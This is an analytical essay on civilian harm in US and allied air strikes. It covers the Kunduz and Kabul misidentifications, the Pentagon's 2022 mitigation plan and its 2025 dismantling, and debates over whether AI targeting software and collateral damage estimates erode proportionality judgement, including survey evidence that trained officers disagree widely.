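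These studies are more convincing about what caused past errors than about which changes reduced them. Their before-and-after comparisons have no control group, and commanders were changing many things at once. Better intelligence, for example, could make missions more successful and reduce mistakes without either effect causing the other. The analysts had also helped design the measures they were judging. Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* describes a significant fall in casualties through 2013 while troop numbers and the pace of operations rose, which would rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the force was doing less. But US troop numbers peaked in 2011, so this argument holds only for the earlier years.

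The true share of misidentifications may be higher than one half, because the sample contains only incidents that somebody recognised as harm to civilians. A farmer whom a unit recorded as a dead insurgent would be missing from it.

### Kunduz, 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed at least 42 people. The intended target was a government intelligence building several hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. The US military's investigation, which commanders described publicly in November 2015 and April 2016, found that several checks had failed in turn.

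The aircraft took off in a hurry to support troops reported to be in contact with the enemy, and the crew left without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. A communications system then failed in flight, so the headquarters at Bagram could not supervise the crew by watching the aircraft's video or sending updated information.

The crew then had to find the intelligence building. They had left their normal orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, and at that distance its coordinates led their sensors to an empty field. They looked for a large building nearby that fitted the verbal description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the sensors pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description over the coordinates. They also saw no hostile activity at the hospital, which should have raised doubts.

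The best remaining chance to prevent the attack came about a minute before it began, when the crew gave headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to hit. The hospital was on headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match. Médecins Sans Frontières reached an American officer by telephone about 12 minutes after the firing began. The attack lasted about half an hour, and the people in charge understood what had happened only after it was over.

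CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* treats Kunduz as a failure of deconfliction, meaning the use of information from humanitarian groups to avoid attacking them. It also attributes the attack to analysts looking mainly for signs of a threat when they study activity at a site, which can make a hospital's ordinary business look suspicious. Comparing two sets of coordinates, at least, does not require AI. A simple program connected to the radio log could have raised the alarm at Bagram.

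### Kabul, 2021

The crew at Kunduz had too little time and a broken data link. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, operators had hours of video and still killed the wrong people. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport, and intelligence suggested that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla.

Operators began to follow a white Corolla that had stopped at a place they associated with the Islamic State. The check that failed here was whether the intelligence referred to this particular car, one of the most common in the city. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Over about eight hours, operators watched Ahmadi and other men carry bags and load containers, and concluded that the containers held explosives. Ahmadi's colleagues later said they held water. Nobody was assigned to argue for the innocent explanation,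 and the Air Force inspector general, who reviewed the strike, recommended giving someone that role in future.

The inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video had also contributed to the mistake, as Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*. The last check before launch was a scan for civilians. On review, the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before launch, though the inspector general thought this was easy to miss in real time. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

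The assessment after the strike also failed. Officials took signs of a second explosion as evidence that the car had carried a bomb, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after journalists had traced Ahmadi's day. It did not discipline anyone, a decision Lewis discussed in PBS NewsHour's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*.

Crootof attributes both strikes to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts in line with what one already believes. The Kabul case is more worrying for AI because eight hours of surveillance seem to have made the operators more confident in a wrong answer, so software that gives staff more information may not prevent mistakes. Lewis and Ilachinski are more hopeful. They reviewed the Kabul strike and concluded that AI tools for narrow jobs, such as alerting staff when somebody new enters the target area, might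 have helped to avert it.

### Why an unknown bystander looks like an enemy

*What I don't know can hurt you*, a 2024 paper by the psychologists Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, reports five experiments with 2,204 participants that tested one possible source of such errors. In the first, 464 Americans read about a pilot who could bomb a farmhouse containing an Islamic State chemical weapons maker and one other person. The share who said the pilot should fire was 24.2 per cent when the other person was described as an innocent farmer, 77.9 per cent when the person was described as another Islamic State soldier, and 58.5 per cent when participants were told nothing about the person.

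In a later sample of 93 people, 61 per cent guessed that the unknown person belonged to the Islamic State, and the average estimate of the probability was 58 per cent. Danielson and colleagues conclude that people tend to treat bystanders as guilty until proven innocent. But if participants had thought the odds even and had answered halfway between the two known cases, about 51 per cent would have approved the strike, not far below the actual 58.5 per cent. The assumption of guilt may therefore explain less than the habit of treating doubt as partial permission. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I also forbids that habit, since it requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one.

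The effect appeared again in 2020, and answers about a war between two invented countries did not differ significantly from answers about the real one. But the effect did not appear in Britain, where 32.5 per cent approved of bombing the unknown bystander, not significantly more than approved of bombing an innocent one. All the participants were members of the public, so the experiments only suggest how trained officers might respond. Danielson and colleagues mention research in which trained police showed less racial bias than civilians when deciding whether to shoot. But they also found some evidence in their own data that people with military ties were more willing to fire on the unknown person.

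### The 2022 action plan

In January 2022, after damaging press reports about strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the US defence secretary ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon published it that August, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. Few of the ideas were new. Congress's audit office found that the plan took up 61 of the 68 recommendations in nine earlier studies.

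The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise commands, and a department-wide instruction followed in December 2023. The Pentagon hired about 166 people. Some mapped where civilians lived and what services they depended on, and others assessed reports of harm. The Army reopened a school for red teams, which challenge the assumptions behind planned strikes. The command for the most secretive special operations developed its own training on cognitive bias. A shared database of incidents was due in October 2025.

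Progress was uneven even before the cuts. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) judged that most objectives were mostly complete by February 2025, but the steering committee had taken until December 2024 to assign responsibility for each action. The Pentagon had also rejected the audit office's recommendation to set performance measures, so there is no good evidence on whether the plan reduced harm. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the plan would almost certainly have reduced harm over the following year. This is plausible, but some of those officials had worked on the plan.

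In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed to abolish or shrink the centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had. The Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors, and many of the specialists left or moved to other jobs. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) and Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* report the scale of the reductions.

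| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff of the centre | 40 in January 2025 | 9 by the end of 2025 |
| Civilian harm team at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East | About 10 | 1 |
| Incident database | Due in October 2025 | Abandoned |
| Funding | $72.8 million estimated as necessary | $11.6 million from Congress for 2026 |

Crootof writes that the Pentagon scrapped the policies and closed the institutions. This is slightly too strong, because the centre and a policy on civilian casualties, both required by federal law, still exist. The under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, argues that a centre with full-time staff satisfies the law. The Department of Defense Inspector General disagrees, because the law also gives the centre specific tasks that it no longer has the tools to do.

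The reduced centre has developed an AI assistant that helps staff analyse data about civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise, it cut the time to produce an assessment by 97 per cent, according to The Intercept. That could help a command with one specialist left, but the figure measures only speed, and someone still has to catch errors in the assessments.

### Lessons that carry over to AI

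The lessons from this work apply to AI to the extent that it takes over tasks in which people used to make these errors.

- Collect data on civilians as well as on the enemy. Analysts who looked only for threats misread a hospital, and a model that learns only from examples of hostile behaviour will have no better idea of what a hospital's traffic looks like.
- Check that the evidence belongs to the target. The misassociations at Kunduz and Kabul joined a true description to the wrong object. Software that combines phone records, video and informers' tips makes such connections in bulk, often without showing the user how.
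- Look again just before the attack. Lewis and Ilachinski criticise collateral damage estimates as snapshots that no standard process updates. A program can produce a target folder in seconds from a photograph that is years old. It could equally compare that photograph with a new one and flag the differences, if somebody asks for this.
- Give somebody the job of disagreeing. With AI, a red team also needs access to the material that the software left out.
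- Count the mistakes. Without reports of civilian harm, developers will score a wrong identification as a success and may train the next version on it. In May 2026 the head of Central Command knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after 13,629 munitions in the war with Iran.
- Test the safeguards themselves. Forces in Afghanistan gave up warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, and the analysts found that total harm then rose, since soldiers had lost one of their few ways of warning people. A rule that a person must approve every AI recommendation also sounds protective, and it needs the same kind of test.

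Lewis and Ilachinski add tactical patience, which means using spare time to check a target before firing. In one of their examples, a helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road and suspected a bomb. Nothing forced the crew to fire at once, so they moved to a different angle and saw that the figures were children. Software that speeds up analysis gives commanders more time for such checks, but they can also use that time on more targets.

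### Whether the lessons fit other wars

Much of this evidence comes from slow campaigns against insurgents, in which American aircraft could usually circle unopposed and each civilian death could turn a village against the government. Restraint had few drawbacks there and clear benefits. In a war between large armies, a delay may let a missile launcher escape and fire, and a drone that waits for a better view may be destroyed.

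Lewis anticipated the objection in the 2013 paper for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, and argued that the lessons also apply to major combat. But the argument relies on cases in which the enemy failed to distinguish itself from the population. Lewis acknowledged that identification had been easier in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when most of the enemy wore uniforms and stayed away from civilian areas. In such a war, the proportion of mistakes due to misidentification could be quite different. The Pentagon later commissioned a study of this problem, *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024).

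The objection is strong against only some of the lessons. Advice on checkpoints, or on using snipers in place of air strikes, is of little use to staff planning missile attacks on another country's bases. Tactical patience will often put forces at too great a disadvantage. But staff who prepare a list of fixed targets before a war have time to compare old photographs with new ones and to check the no-strike list, whoever the enemy is. These checks matter more in a large war, because staff will rely on more target folders that nobody has opened recently. The finding that protecting civilians does not reduce military effectiveness is the least likely to apply in a large war.

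### An institution that forgets

The United States discarded its own lessons, which is a harder problem for this view. In one way this supports Crootof, who argues that AI is dangerous in this kind of institution. But it also undermines the claim that armed forces know how to prevent these mistakes. A few dozen specialists knew how, and most of the working knowledge was probably lost when they left.

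The forgetting began before 2025. Lewis found in 2013 that lessons about checkpoints in Iraq did not seem to have reached Afghanistan, and that lessons about air strikes in Afghanistan did not reach the NATO forces that bombed Libya. Years later, Defense Daily asked Lewis why nobody had calibrated the collateral damage estimates against real results. Lewis replied that scores of other recommendations had also not been carried out, because nobody was responsible for them and they had no dedicated resources. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), written by researchers who had reviewed the problem for Congress, described civilian harm as "important to everyone but a priority for no one". The years from 2022 to 2024 look more like an exception than the Pentagon's normal practice.

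Making the lessons last is therefore a separate task from learning them. Congress tried to do this by statute, which preserved the centre but not its capacity. An honest mistake is usually not a war crime and often gives the victims no legal claim, so Crootof would add outside pressure through mechanisms that compensate victims and make careless targeting costly to the state. Software might also help a little, since a warning built into a targeting program remains when staff leave. But whoever controls the program can switch the warning off, perhaps with less notice than dismissing 30 people would require.

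## The view that AI changes the judgement itself

Crootof and Lewis treat a mistaken strike mainly as a failure that better information could have prevented. Some legal scholars raise an objection that would hold even with perfect information. They argue that deciding whether civilian deaths would be excessive is different from counting them, and that software replaces the decision with a count. A commander who signs off on the result has approved the attack without doing the weighing that the rule of proportionality requires.

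Jessica Dorsey, Marta Bo and Taylor Woodcock have developed this argument in academic work on decision-support systems. Human Rights Watch brought it to diplomats in Geneva in June 2026 with *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing that calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states put safeguards in place.

### Weighing without a common unit

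Proportionality compares dead civilians and ruined homes with gains such as a cut supply line, and hardly anyone disputes that there is no common unit for measuring them. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual says that the comparison does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis, in a passage quoted in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024). The Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I calls for common sense and good faith from commanders.

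Woodcock applies this to two kinds of software: programs that give the commander information, such as the number of people in a building, and programs that recommend an answer, such as "proportionate". The second kind would compare the proposed attack with the examples in its training data and report how well it fits the pattern. But the commander has to judge this attack in its own circumstances, which may include something that has never come up before (for example, that the bridge is the only way out of the city this week). Woodcock also argues that, beyond outcomes, the law requires a decision of a certain quality, made by somebody who understands what a death is.

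Engineers can check whether a program has correctly recognised a tank, but they have no comparable way to check whether four deaths were excessive. The closest substitutes for a right answer are commanders' past approvals and a few court judgments. A program trained on those approvals would learn what staffs have tolerated. If staffs had been too lenient, the program would reproduce that leniency and still score well in testing.

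Dorsey (2025) is also worried about software that only informs commanders. *Proportionality under Pressure* describes a long trend towards translating legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistical models, which Dorsey expects AI to speed up. Software can influence a commander's judgement through anchoring, in which the first figure people see pulls their later judgements towards it. A commander who has read "four expected deaths" and then hears about a family in the basement may raise the estimate to six without reconsidering the whole attack. Software can also narrow the choice by ranking three courses of action and leaving out a fourth.

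The argument also concerns the order of the legal duties. Dorsey's *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) treats proportionality as a last safeguard, which applies to the harm that remains after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. Showing staff an estimate of four deaths at the outset can lead them to discuss whether that number is acceptable before anyone has asked whether the deaths could be avoided.

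Human Rights Watch adds that a commander who cannot tell how unreliable an output is may apply the law to an inaccurate picture of the situation. Automation bias makes this more likely.

### How numbers entered targeting before AI

Dorsey traces the trend back to Vietnam. American officials used the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure how far the South Vietnamese government controlled the countryside, using indicators such as enemy presence in each village. The statistics were innovative, but the inputs were subjective and people manipulated them, so the results gave a poor picture of life in the villages. Critics later used the term "McNamara fallacy", after Robert McNamara, the defence secretary of the time, for treating whatever is hard to measure as if it did not matter.

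The phrase "collateral damage" came into military use in the same era, along with the first methods for estimating it. Those methods at first dealt mainly with infrastructure and only later with deaths. After 2001, American staffs had tables showing how many people were likely to be in a given area, and software, including a program known as "Bugsplat", that used imagery to forecast civilian harm.

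Under the casualty cut-off value, such forecasts determined who could approve a strike. The cut-off was reportedly 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although Dorsey dates the formal measure to 2011. In the later campaign against the Islamic State, it varied with the type of target and how built-up the area was. Some commands set it at zero, so any expected death required senior approval. The Pentagon had dropped the measure from its doctrine by 2018.

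Dorsey objects that people come to treat the cut-off as the number of deaths the law allows, which it was never meant to be. If an officer may approve any strike expected to cause fewer than five deaths, four starts to look normal, and the officer has less reason to look for a way to reduce the number to two.

Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights before becoming director of Human Rights Watch's Washington office, told Defense Daily that without a cut-off or something similar, nothing forces commanders to discuss what civilian casualties are acceptable. She and Dorsey could both be right, because a cut-off starts a discussion about strikes above it but may also mean that strikes below it are no longer discussed.

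This history counts against the claim that lessons from human staffs transfer badly to AI. If numbers were already replacing judgement in 2003, AI did not start the process, as Dorsey acknowledges, and the record of cut-offs is some of the best available evidence about what AI will do. AI adds many more estimates, produced faster and by methods that are harder to trace.

### A collateral damage estimate, step by step

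The American method is fairly well documented because the Pentagon has released parts of an older edition of the manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Commanders must apply the method when they evaluate proportionality. It has five levels of increasing detail, from an initial check to a casualty analysis, and a strike that raises no concern at an early level does not have to go through them all.

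An invented example shows how the estimate works. The target is a small enemy radio relay next to an apartment block with 2,000 square metres of floor space.

1. **Target.** The analyst starts from an object that somebody else has already identified. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the first of the method's basic questions to reflect that positive identification is not primarily the analyst's job. If the relay is really a mobile phone shop, the rest of the calculation can be flawless and still be useless.
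2. **Weapon effects.** Reference tables give each weapon a collateral effects radius, the distance within which it may harm people or property nearby. The analyst looks up the bomb that the planners want to use.
3. **Nearby structures.** The analyst draws that radius around the relay and looks for civilian buildings and no-strike entries inside it. A quarter of the apartment block falls within the circle. Planners now consider a smaller bomb, another fuse or a different time of day. In this case they have already chosen the smallest bomb that will destroy the relay.
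4. **Population estimate.** Tables give the usual number of people for a type of building, here 20 per 1,000 square metres at night and 8 by day. The analyst multiplies the number of people within the radius by a casualty factor, which depends on the class of weapon. The factor here is 0.4 and covers deaths only.
5. **Referral level.** The staff compares the result with the rules of engagement to see who may approve the strike. The cut-off in this campaign is five.

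| Invented estimate | Night | Day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the apartment block | 40 | 16 |
| People in the quarter within the radius | 10 | 4 |
| Expected deaths | 4 | 1.6 |

The figure of 40 people is an average for buildings of that kind, and nobody has counted the residents of this one. Tonight the block may be empty, or full of residents' relatives who have fled another district.

Analysts qualify to use the method in five days, with 12 hours of practical exercises, according to a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). That seems reasonable for a procedure that consists largely of looking up values and multiplying them. But such a procedure leaves most of the work of judging proportionality to be done after the analyst has finished.

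### Four expected deaths, and an average of three

In the invented case, the night attack passes the cut-off, so a fairly junior officer may approve it. But if the enemy has two other relays and will replace this one by morning, the relay is a minor target, and killing four people to interrupt some radio traffic for a few hours would probably be excessive. The cut-off doesn't reflect this, because neither it nor the estimate includes military advantage.

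The night attack may also breach the duty to take precautions. Expected deaths fall to 1.6 by day, so the planners should probably wait if the relay will still be there at noon. An attack can meet the cut-off by a wide margin and still fail both legal tests.

Defenders of existing practice would correctly answer that the officer still has to judge military advantage and precautions. Whether officers do so in practice once a strike has passed the cut-off depends on their habits, and Dorsey offers more argument than measurement on that point.

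In a second invented example, two targets are of equal value. An attack on the first will certainly kill three civilians who work there. The second stands beside a hall that is empty nine evenings in ten and holds 30 people on the tenth, all of whom would die in an attack. The expected number of deaths in the second attack is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3, the same as in the first, so both attacks fall below a cut-off of five.

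Yet a commander should handle the two attacks differently. A drone could look at the hall just before the second attack, and the crew could hold off if the lights were on. That would bring the expected deaths close to zero and delay the attack on one evening in ten. Another look at the first target would save nobody. The average therefore does not show how much a precaution would help, and Article 57 requires the precaution if it is feasible. The treaty's phrase "may be expected" does not settle whether a commander should go by the average, the most likely outcome or the worst plausible one.

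This is a problem with the average, not with using numbers. A program could as easily display "a 90 per cent chance of none and a 10 per cent chance of 30" as "three", and the commander would then be better informed than with no figures.

The radio relay case is harder to repair in this way, because somebody would have to give the military advantage a number. Vestner describes a model that assigns numerical weights to civilian harm and to benefits such as ground gained, disruption of the enemy and preservation of the attacker's own forces, takes probabilities into account, and compares the harm with the benefits. If each death counts as one, four deaths are excessive when the relay counts as three but not when it counts as five.

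So somebody still does the weighing when they choose between three and five. That person may be an engineer or a staff officer working months earlier, who knows nothing about this street or relay. The commander who later reads "not excessive" is reading that person's judgement, presented as a calculation. This seems to be the best version of the critique, because more accurate data about the apartment block would not answer it.

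### A simulated assessment

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a human operator and an AI system working together to assess the proportionality of an attack over an hour of planning. The hypothetical cyberattack would disable a coastal city's air defences for 60 minutes so that aircraft could get through, but it might also cut data links used by hospitals and maritime traffic control.

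The model tracks six quantities: the human's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the human's trust in the AI, the authority delegated to the AI, and the human's mental workload. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values, among them 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for shared awareness and 0.20 for authority. Equations then determine how each quantity changes. The one for authority is:

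rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is 0.35, so the AI's authority at first rises at a rate of 0.18. It can start to fall only after trust drops below about 0.19, or lower still if any shared awareness remains. The mission roughly follows this pattern. For the first half hour the partners learn from each other and the proportionality score stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses, the AI abruptly loses its authority, and the score turns negative. The score is positive for 44 per cent of the mission window, which Maathuis and Cools treat as a failure to meet the legal standard, so the force must delay, replan or abandon the attack.

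Under the model's assumptions, an arrangement that looks stable for half an hour can fail suddenly if trust falls faster than the controls on the AI can respond. Designers could use this finding to decide what to test with real staff.

The model provides no evidence about how people judge proportionality, since no people took part. The 44 per cent is the share of an hour for which the score is positive. It is not an error rate or the probability that the attack is lawful, and no legal rule depends on it. Part of the fall in the score is an artefact, because the model makes military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority. Disabling the air defences would give the aircraft the same opening whoever had done the assessment.

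Maathuis and Cools regard the result as a sign that the model works, because it reproduces the caution expected from doctrine. The result may be better evidence for Dorsey's concern. The score looks like a legal finding, and a commander who saw only the score could not tell that it had dropped partly because of an assumption about delegated authority.

### The reply that numbers make the law more objective

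Like Dorsey, Vestner expects judgement to shift from qualitative to quantitative, but is much less troubled by this. The law on attacks is vague partly because states like to keep their freedom of action. Software cannot work with a word like "doubt" until somebody specifies what it means, so armed forces that use AI will have to state how they apply the law. If allies share their settings, common standards may follow.

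The rule on doubt is one of Vestner's examples. A force might decide that it must be 80 per cent certain that an apparent civilian is not one. The threshold could not be below 50 per cent, since the force would then be more doubtful than certain. If the program's confidence levels are accurate, then of 1,000 people it identifies as non-civilians with exactly 80 per cent confidence, about 200 are civilians. With the figure stated, a parliament could ask a minister to defend that error rate, whereas it could do much less with an assurance that officers resolve all doubts reasonably.

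Numerical limits also make it easier for outsiders to show that a standard has changed. A former legal adviser to the Israeli armed forces told the NZ Herald that in 2014 they accepted one civilian death for a high-level target. In the later Gaza war they accepted about 15 for one low-level Hamas member, according to the Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, which relies on soldiers' testimony. But the case also shows that a precise standard gives little protection when a government can change it. A staff that consistently applied a limit of 15 would kill more civilians than a staff that erratically applied a limit of one.

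Forces can also correct a numerical estimate. Defense Daily reported the argument that a force which finds that it systematically underestimates civilian casualties can recalibrate its method, and that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom. The argument is strong for forecasts of harm, because investigators can compare the forecast with the number of people who died. The United States could have made this comparison but rarely did, as Lewis complained.

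The point does not apply to excessiveness. After the attack on the relay, investigators may find that five people died instead of four and adjust the casualty factor, but nothing they find at the site will show whether the relay should have counted as three or five. Vestner is therefore convincing about estimates of harm and about making policies explicit, but giving the relay a more precise value would not make that value more correct.

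### Software that looks for civilians

The more practical reply to the critics is that software may find civilians whom a military staff would miss. Many of the strikes that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed involved civilians whose presence was unexpected.

*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a "collateral concern check" demonstrated by the data company Palantir. The tool searches within a set distance of a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites. It always consults the no-strike list, but that list can be out of date, so users can add sources such as phone locations, recent photographs and material from aid groups. Separate AI tools can look for people moving through the area, and the user confirms or rejects each detection. The commander's organisation chooses the distance, the sources and the number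 of checks, so the protection depends heavily on these choices. The article is an account of a sales demonstration and gives no figures on how many civilians the tools find or miss.

Software can also help planners estimate harm that occurs later and further away. Geairon, in *Deciding under algorithms*, uses the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. A planner without a model may know only that a blackout would affect hospitals. A model of the grid can estimate how long the power would be out, which districts would lose it and when the water pumps would stop. The commander can then no longer say that the harm was unforeseeable, so the software makes the legal duty more demanding. Yet Geairon warns that such models leave out what nobody has recorded, including improvised repairs and the informal routes by which aid travels. They also handle some losses badly.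 For example, the closure of a school that also serves as a shelter and meeting place is harder to quantify than a power cut.

Israel's phone-tracking system in Gaza is a more worrying example. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a map that divided the territory into 620 blocks and coloured each by how much of its population had left. The system tracked more than a million phones. Officers told journalists that the system informed what the forces could do in a given place and which weapons they would use.

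Human Rights Watch points out that locating a phone by the masts it can reach is imprecise, and that people in Gaza had lost mains electricity and much of the telephone network. The errors do not cancel out, because a family whose phones have run down disappears from the count, and this is most likely in the districts with the worst damage. Researchers also found data online, apparently published by the Israeli military in error, that seemed to come from this system or a similar one. The population figures in the data matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not establish when forces used the system or what other intelligence they combined it with, so outsiders cannot say how many strikes it affected.

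Forty active phones in a building are good evidence that people are inside, but the absence of active phones is poor evidence that it is empty. A force could therefore allow staff to add civilians to an estimate because of phone data, but not to remove them because of phone data alone. Even then, staff might take a search that found no active phones as a sign that the area was clear of civilians.

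Better information does not necessarily reduce total deaths either. David Deptula, a retired American general who ran air operations early in the Afghan war, welcomes these tools. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that approval for a strike in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days because commanders demanded certainty that no civilian would be harmed. If software gives commanders that assurance sooner, more strikes will go ahead. The campaign as a whole could then kill more people, even if each strike is safer than it would have been.

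These points do not answer the critics' objection to a program that declares an attack proportionate. Their case is much weaker against software that only searches for civilians, since the commander still has to decide what the result means. The moratorium proposed by Human Rights Watch does not clearly distinguish between these two uses. Read broadly, it would also stop a force from calling off an attack because an AI system had detected children at the target.

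## How consistently trained people judge proportionality

Defenders of existing practice want to leave proportionality to trained officers, and their critics want to protect the same judgement from software. People who study past errors mostly blame bad information, which assumes that a well-informed commander would decide sensibly. All three positions depend on trained judgement being fairly good. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested this in *Unreliable protection* (2020) by giving many people the same hypothetical attacks and comparing their answers.

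### The experiment

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes a survey of 289 academic experts in the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

Statman and colleagues judged reliability by whether experts who read the same facts gave similar answers, and whether those answers changed with facts that ought to matter, such as the importance of the target. They also checked for bias, meaning answers that changed when only something irrelevant was different.

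The experts and officers responded well to the relevant facts, and the public did not. Michel Paradis, a human rights lawyer, gave New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) an example of this kind of sensitivity. He said the US military might accept one or two likely civilian deaths in a strike on an al-Qaeda member who is plotting an attack, and more if the target is Osama bin Laden.

Neither the academic experts nor the officers agreed closely on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. The Israel Democracy Institute reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans in both groups. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

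People can understand a rule well and still disagree widely about how to apply it. In a hypothetical example, one officer would accept up to 2 civilian deaths to destroy a radio relay and up to 10 to destroy a headquarters, while another would accept up to 20 and 100. Both respond to the target's importance in the same way, accepting five times as many deaths for the headquarters as for the relay, but they would disagree about any attack on the relay likely to kill between 3 and 20 civilians.

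The experts could not supply what Sulitzeanu-Kenan described as a coefficient, the number by which to multiply a target's military value to get the number of deaths permitted. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said. Vestner's model needs the same number to weigh a relay against four deaths.

How much this difference matters depends on the campaign. Both officers would approve an attack on the relay if they expected it to kill nobody, and refuse if they expected it to kill 200. Most of the harm that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed was to civilians whom the attackers had not expected to harm, so officers with very different limits could have approved the same strikes. In a campaign where estimates often reach a dozen civilian deaths, whether an attack happens could depend on which officer decides.

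### Officers on their own and officers in a staff

The officers in the experiment judged written scenarios on their own. A commander planning a real attack has analysts and a lawyer, and can often ask for another look at the target. Statman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their results cast doubt on how reliably proportionality protects civilians, even when both sides try to follow it. Applying findings about individuals to armed forces in this way needs some justification.

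In an article for Just Security, Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen had objected to an earlier survey on proportionality. They argued that a fair assessment has to consider the attack from the point of view of the commander who decided on it. They thought surveys encourage people to count deaths and guess at the target's value without understanding the situation. The survey's author replied in *“Proportionate” Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*, also in Just Security, and listed their complaints, which were that the survey lacked context, focused on results instead of expectations, and asked the wrong people.

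Only some of these criticisms apply to Statman's experiment. Serving officers are plainly the right people to ask, and a commander has to set a limit on acceptable deaths before an attack anyway. The criticism that the scenarios give too little context is stronger. If a scenario does not say whether the enemy could replace the target by morning, one officer may assume that it could and another that it could not. Some of their disagreement would then be about a fact that a staff could look up. But more information also gives officers more considerations to weigh differently.

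Discussion might also narrow the disagreement, though probably less than one would hope. Suppose the limits that individual officers set have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 deaths. If the differences were purely personal, averaging the answers of five officers would reduce the standard deviation between groups to about 4.5. But members of a staff share a nationality, a training system and a commander. If these influences account for half the variance, the standard deviation falls only to about 7.7. Real staffs also don't average their answers. The commander decides, and a lawyer with a good argument may change the decision or may not speak up.

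Survey answers may also be a poor guide to behaviour in war. The Israeli officers gave the more restrained answers of the two groups, yet soldiers who testified about the later Gaza war described much looser limits. Orders can override the limit an officer would set alone.

So the experiment is good evidence that trained individuals disagree, but weaker evidence that armed forces do. Even so, people who rely on institutional experience now need to show that the procedure leads different commanders to similar decisions, and listing its steps doesn't show that. A casualty cut-off value, for example, makes officers refer the same strikes to generals, but the generals can still disagree about whether those strikes are proportionate.

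### Judging the process or the person

Since nobody agrees on an acceptable number of civilian casualties, Amichai Cohen, who directs a programme on national security at the Israel Democracy Institute, would judge a force by the process it followed before the attack and by how it investigated the harm afterwards. Courts and inspectors can check both. This approach would suit defenders of existing practice, although American capacity to investigate harm has shrunk badly. It would not remove the disagreement, because two staffs can follow the same steps with the same evidence and still reach opposite decisions about whether to attack.

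*In Bello Proportionality* (2022; "in bello" is Latin for "in war"), by Statman's team, argues that disagreement on this scale casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct mainly by the character behind it. Applied to an air strike, this approach would shift attention from whether 12 deaths are excessive to whether a commander with courage, restraint and real concern for civilians would give the order.

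The proposal has some merit as advice on choosing and training commanders, because a person who minds killing civilians will look for a smaller bomb or a later hour without a rule requiring it. It is much less promising as a legal standard. Two conscientious commanders may still set their limits at 5 and 50 civilian deaths, and the second commander's anguish does not protect the civilians. The proposal also gives a software engineer nothing to calculate. It supports the critics who want a person to do the weighing, but accepting it means admitting that the outcome depends heavily on which person does it.

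### No agreed answer to learn from

Engineers would need attacks labelled "excessive" or "not excessive" to train or grade a program that judges proportionality, and Statman's results suggest that qualified people would disagree on many of the labels.

In a hypothetical case, ten officers consider the same target, and each gives the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept. Their answers are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 100. The planned attack will probably kill nine civilians, so five officers would approve it and five would refuse. An AI program that recommends for or against the attack would match the judgment of exactly half of them either way, and better software could not raise that share.

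The engineers could combine the ten answers into a single limit. The median is 9 deaths and the average is 20.4, so an attack likely to kill 15 people would be excessive under the median but acceptable under the average. Using the average instead of the median would more than double the permitted deaths, and the person making that choice might have no targeting experience.

There may be a right answer even though the ten officers disagree, because some of them may be wrong. But if nobody can identify that answer, it cannot be used to train or grade a program.

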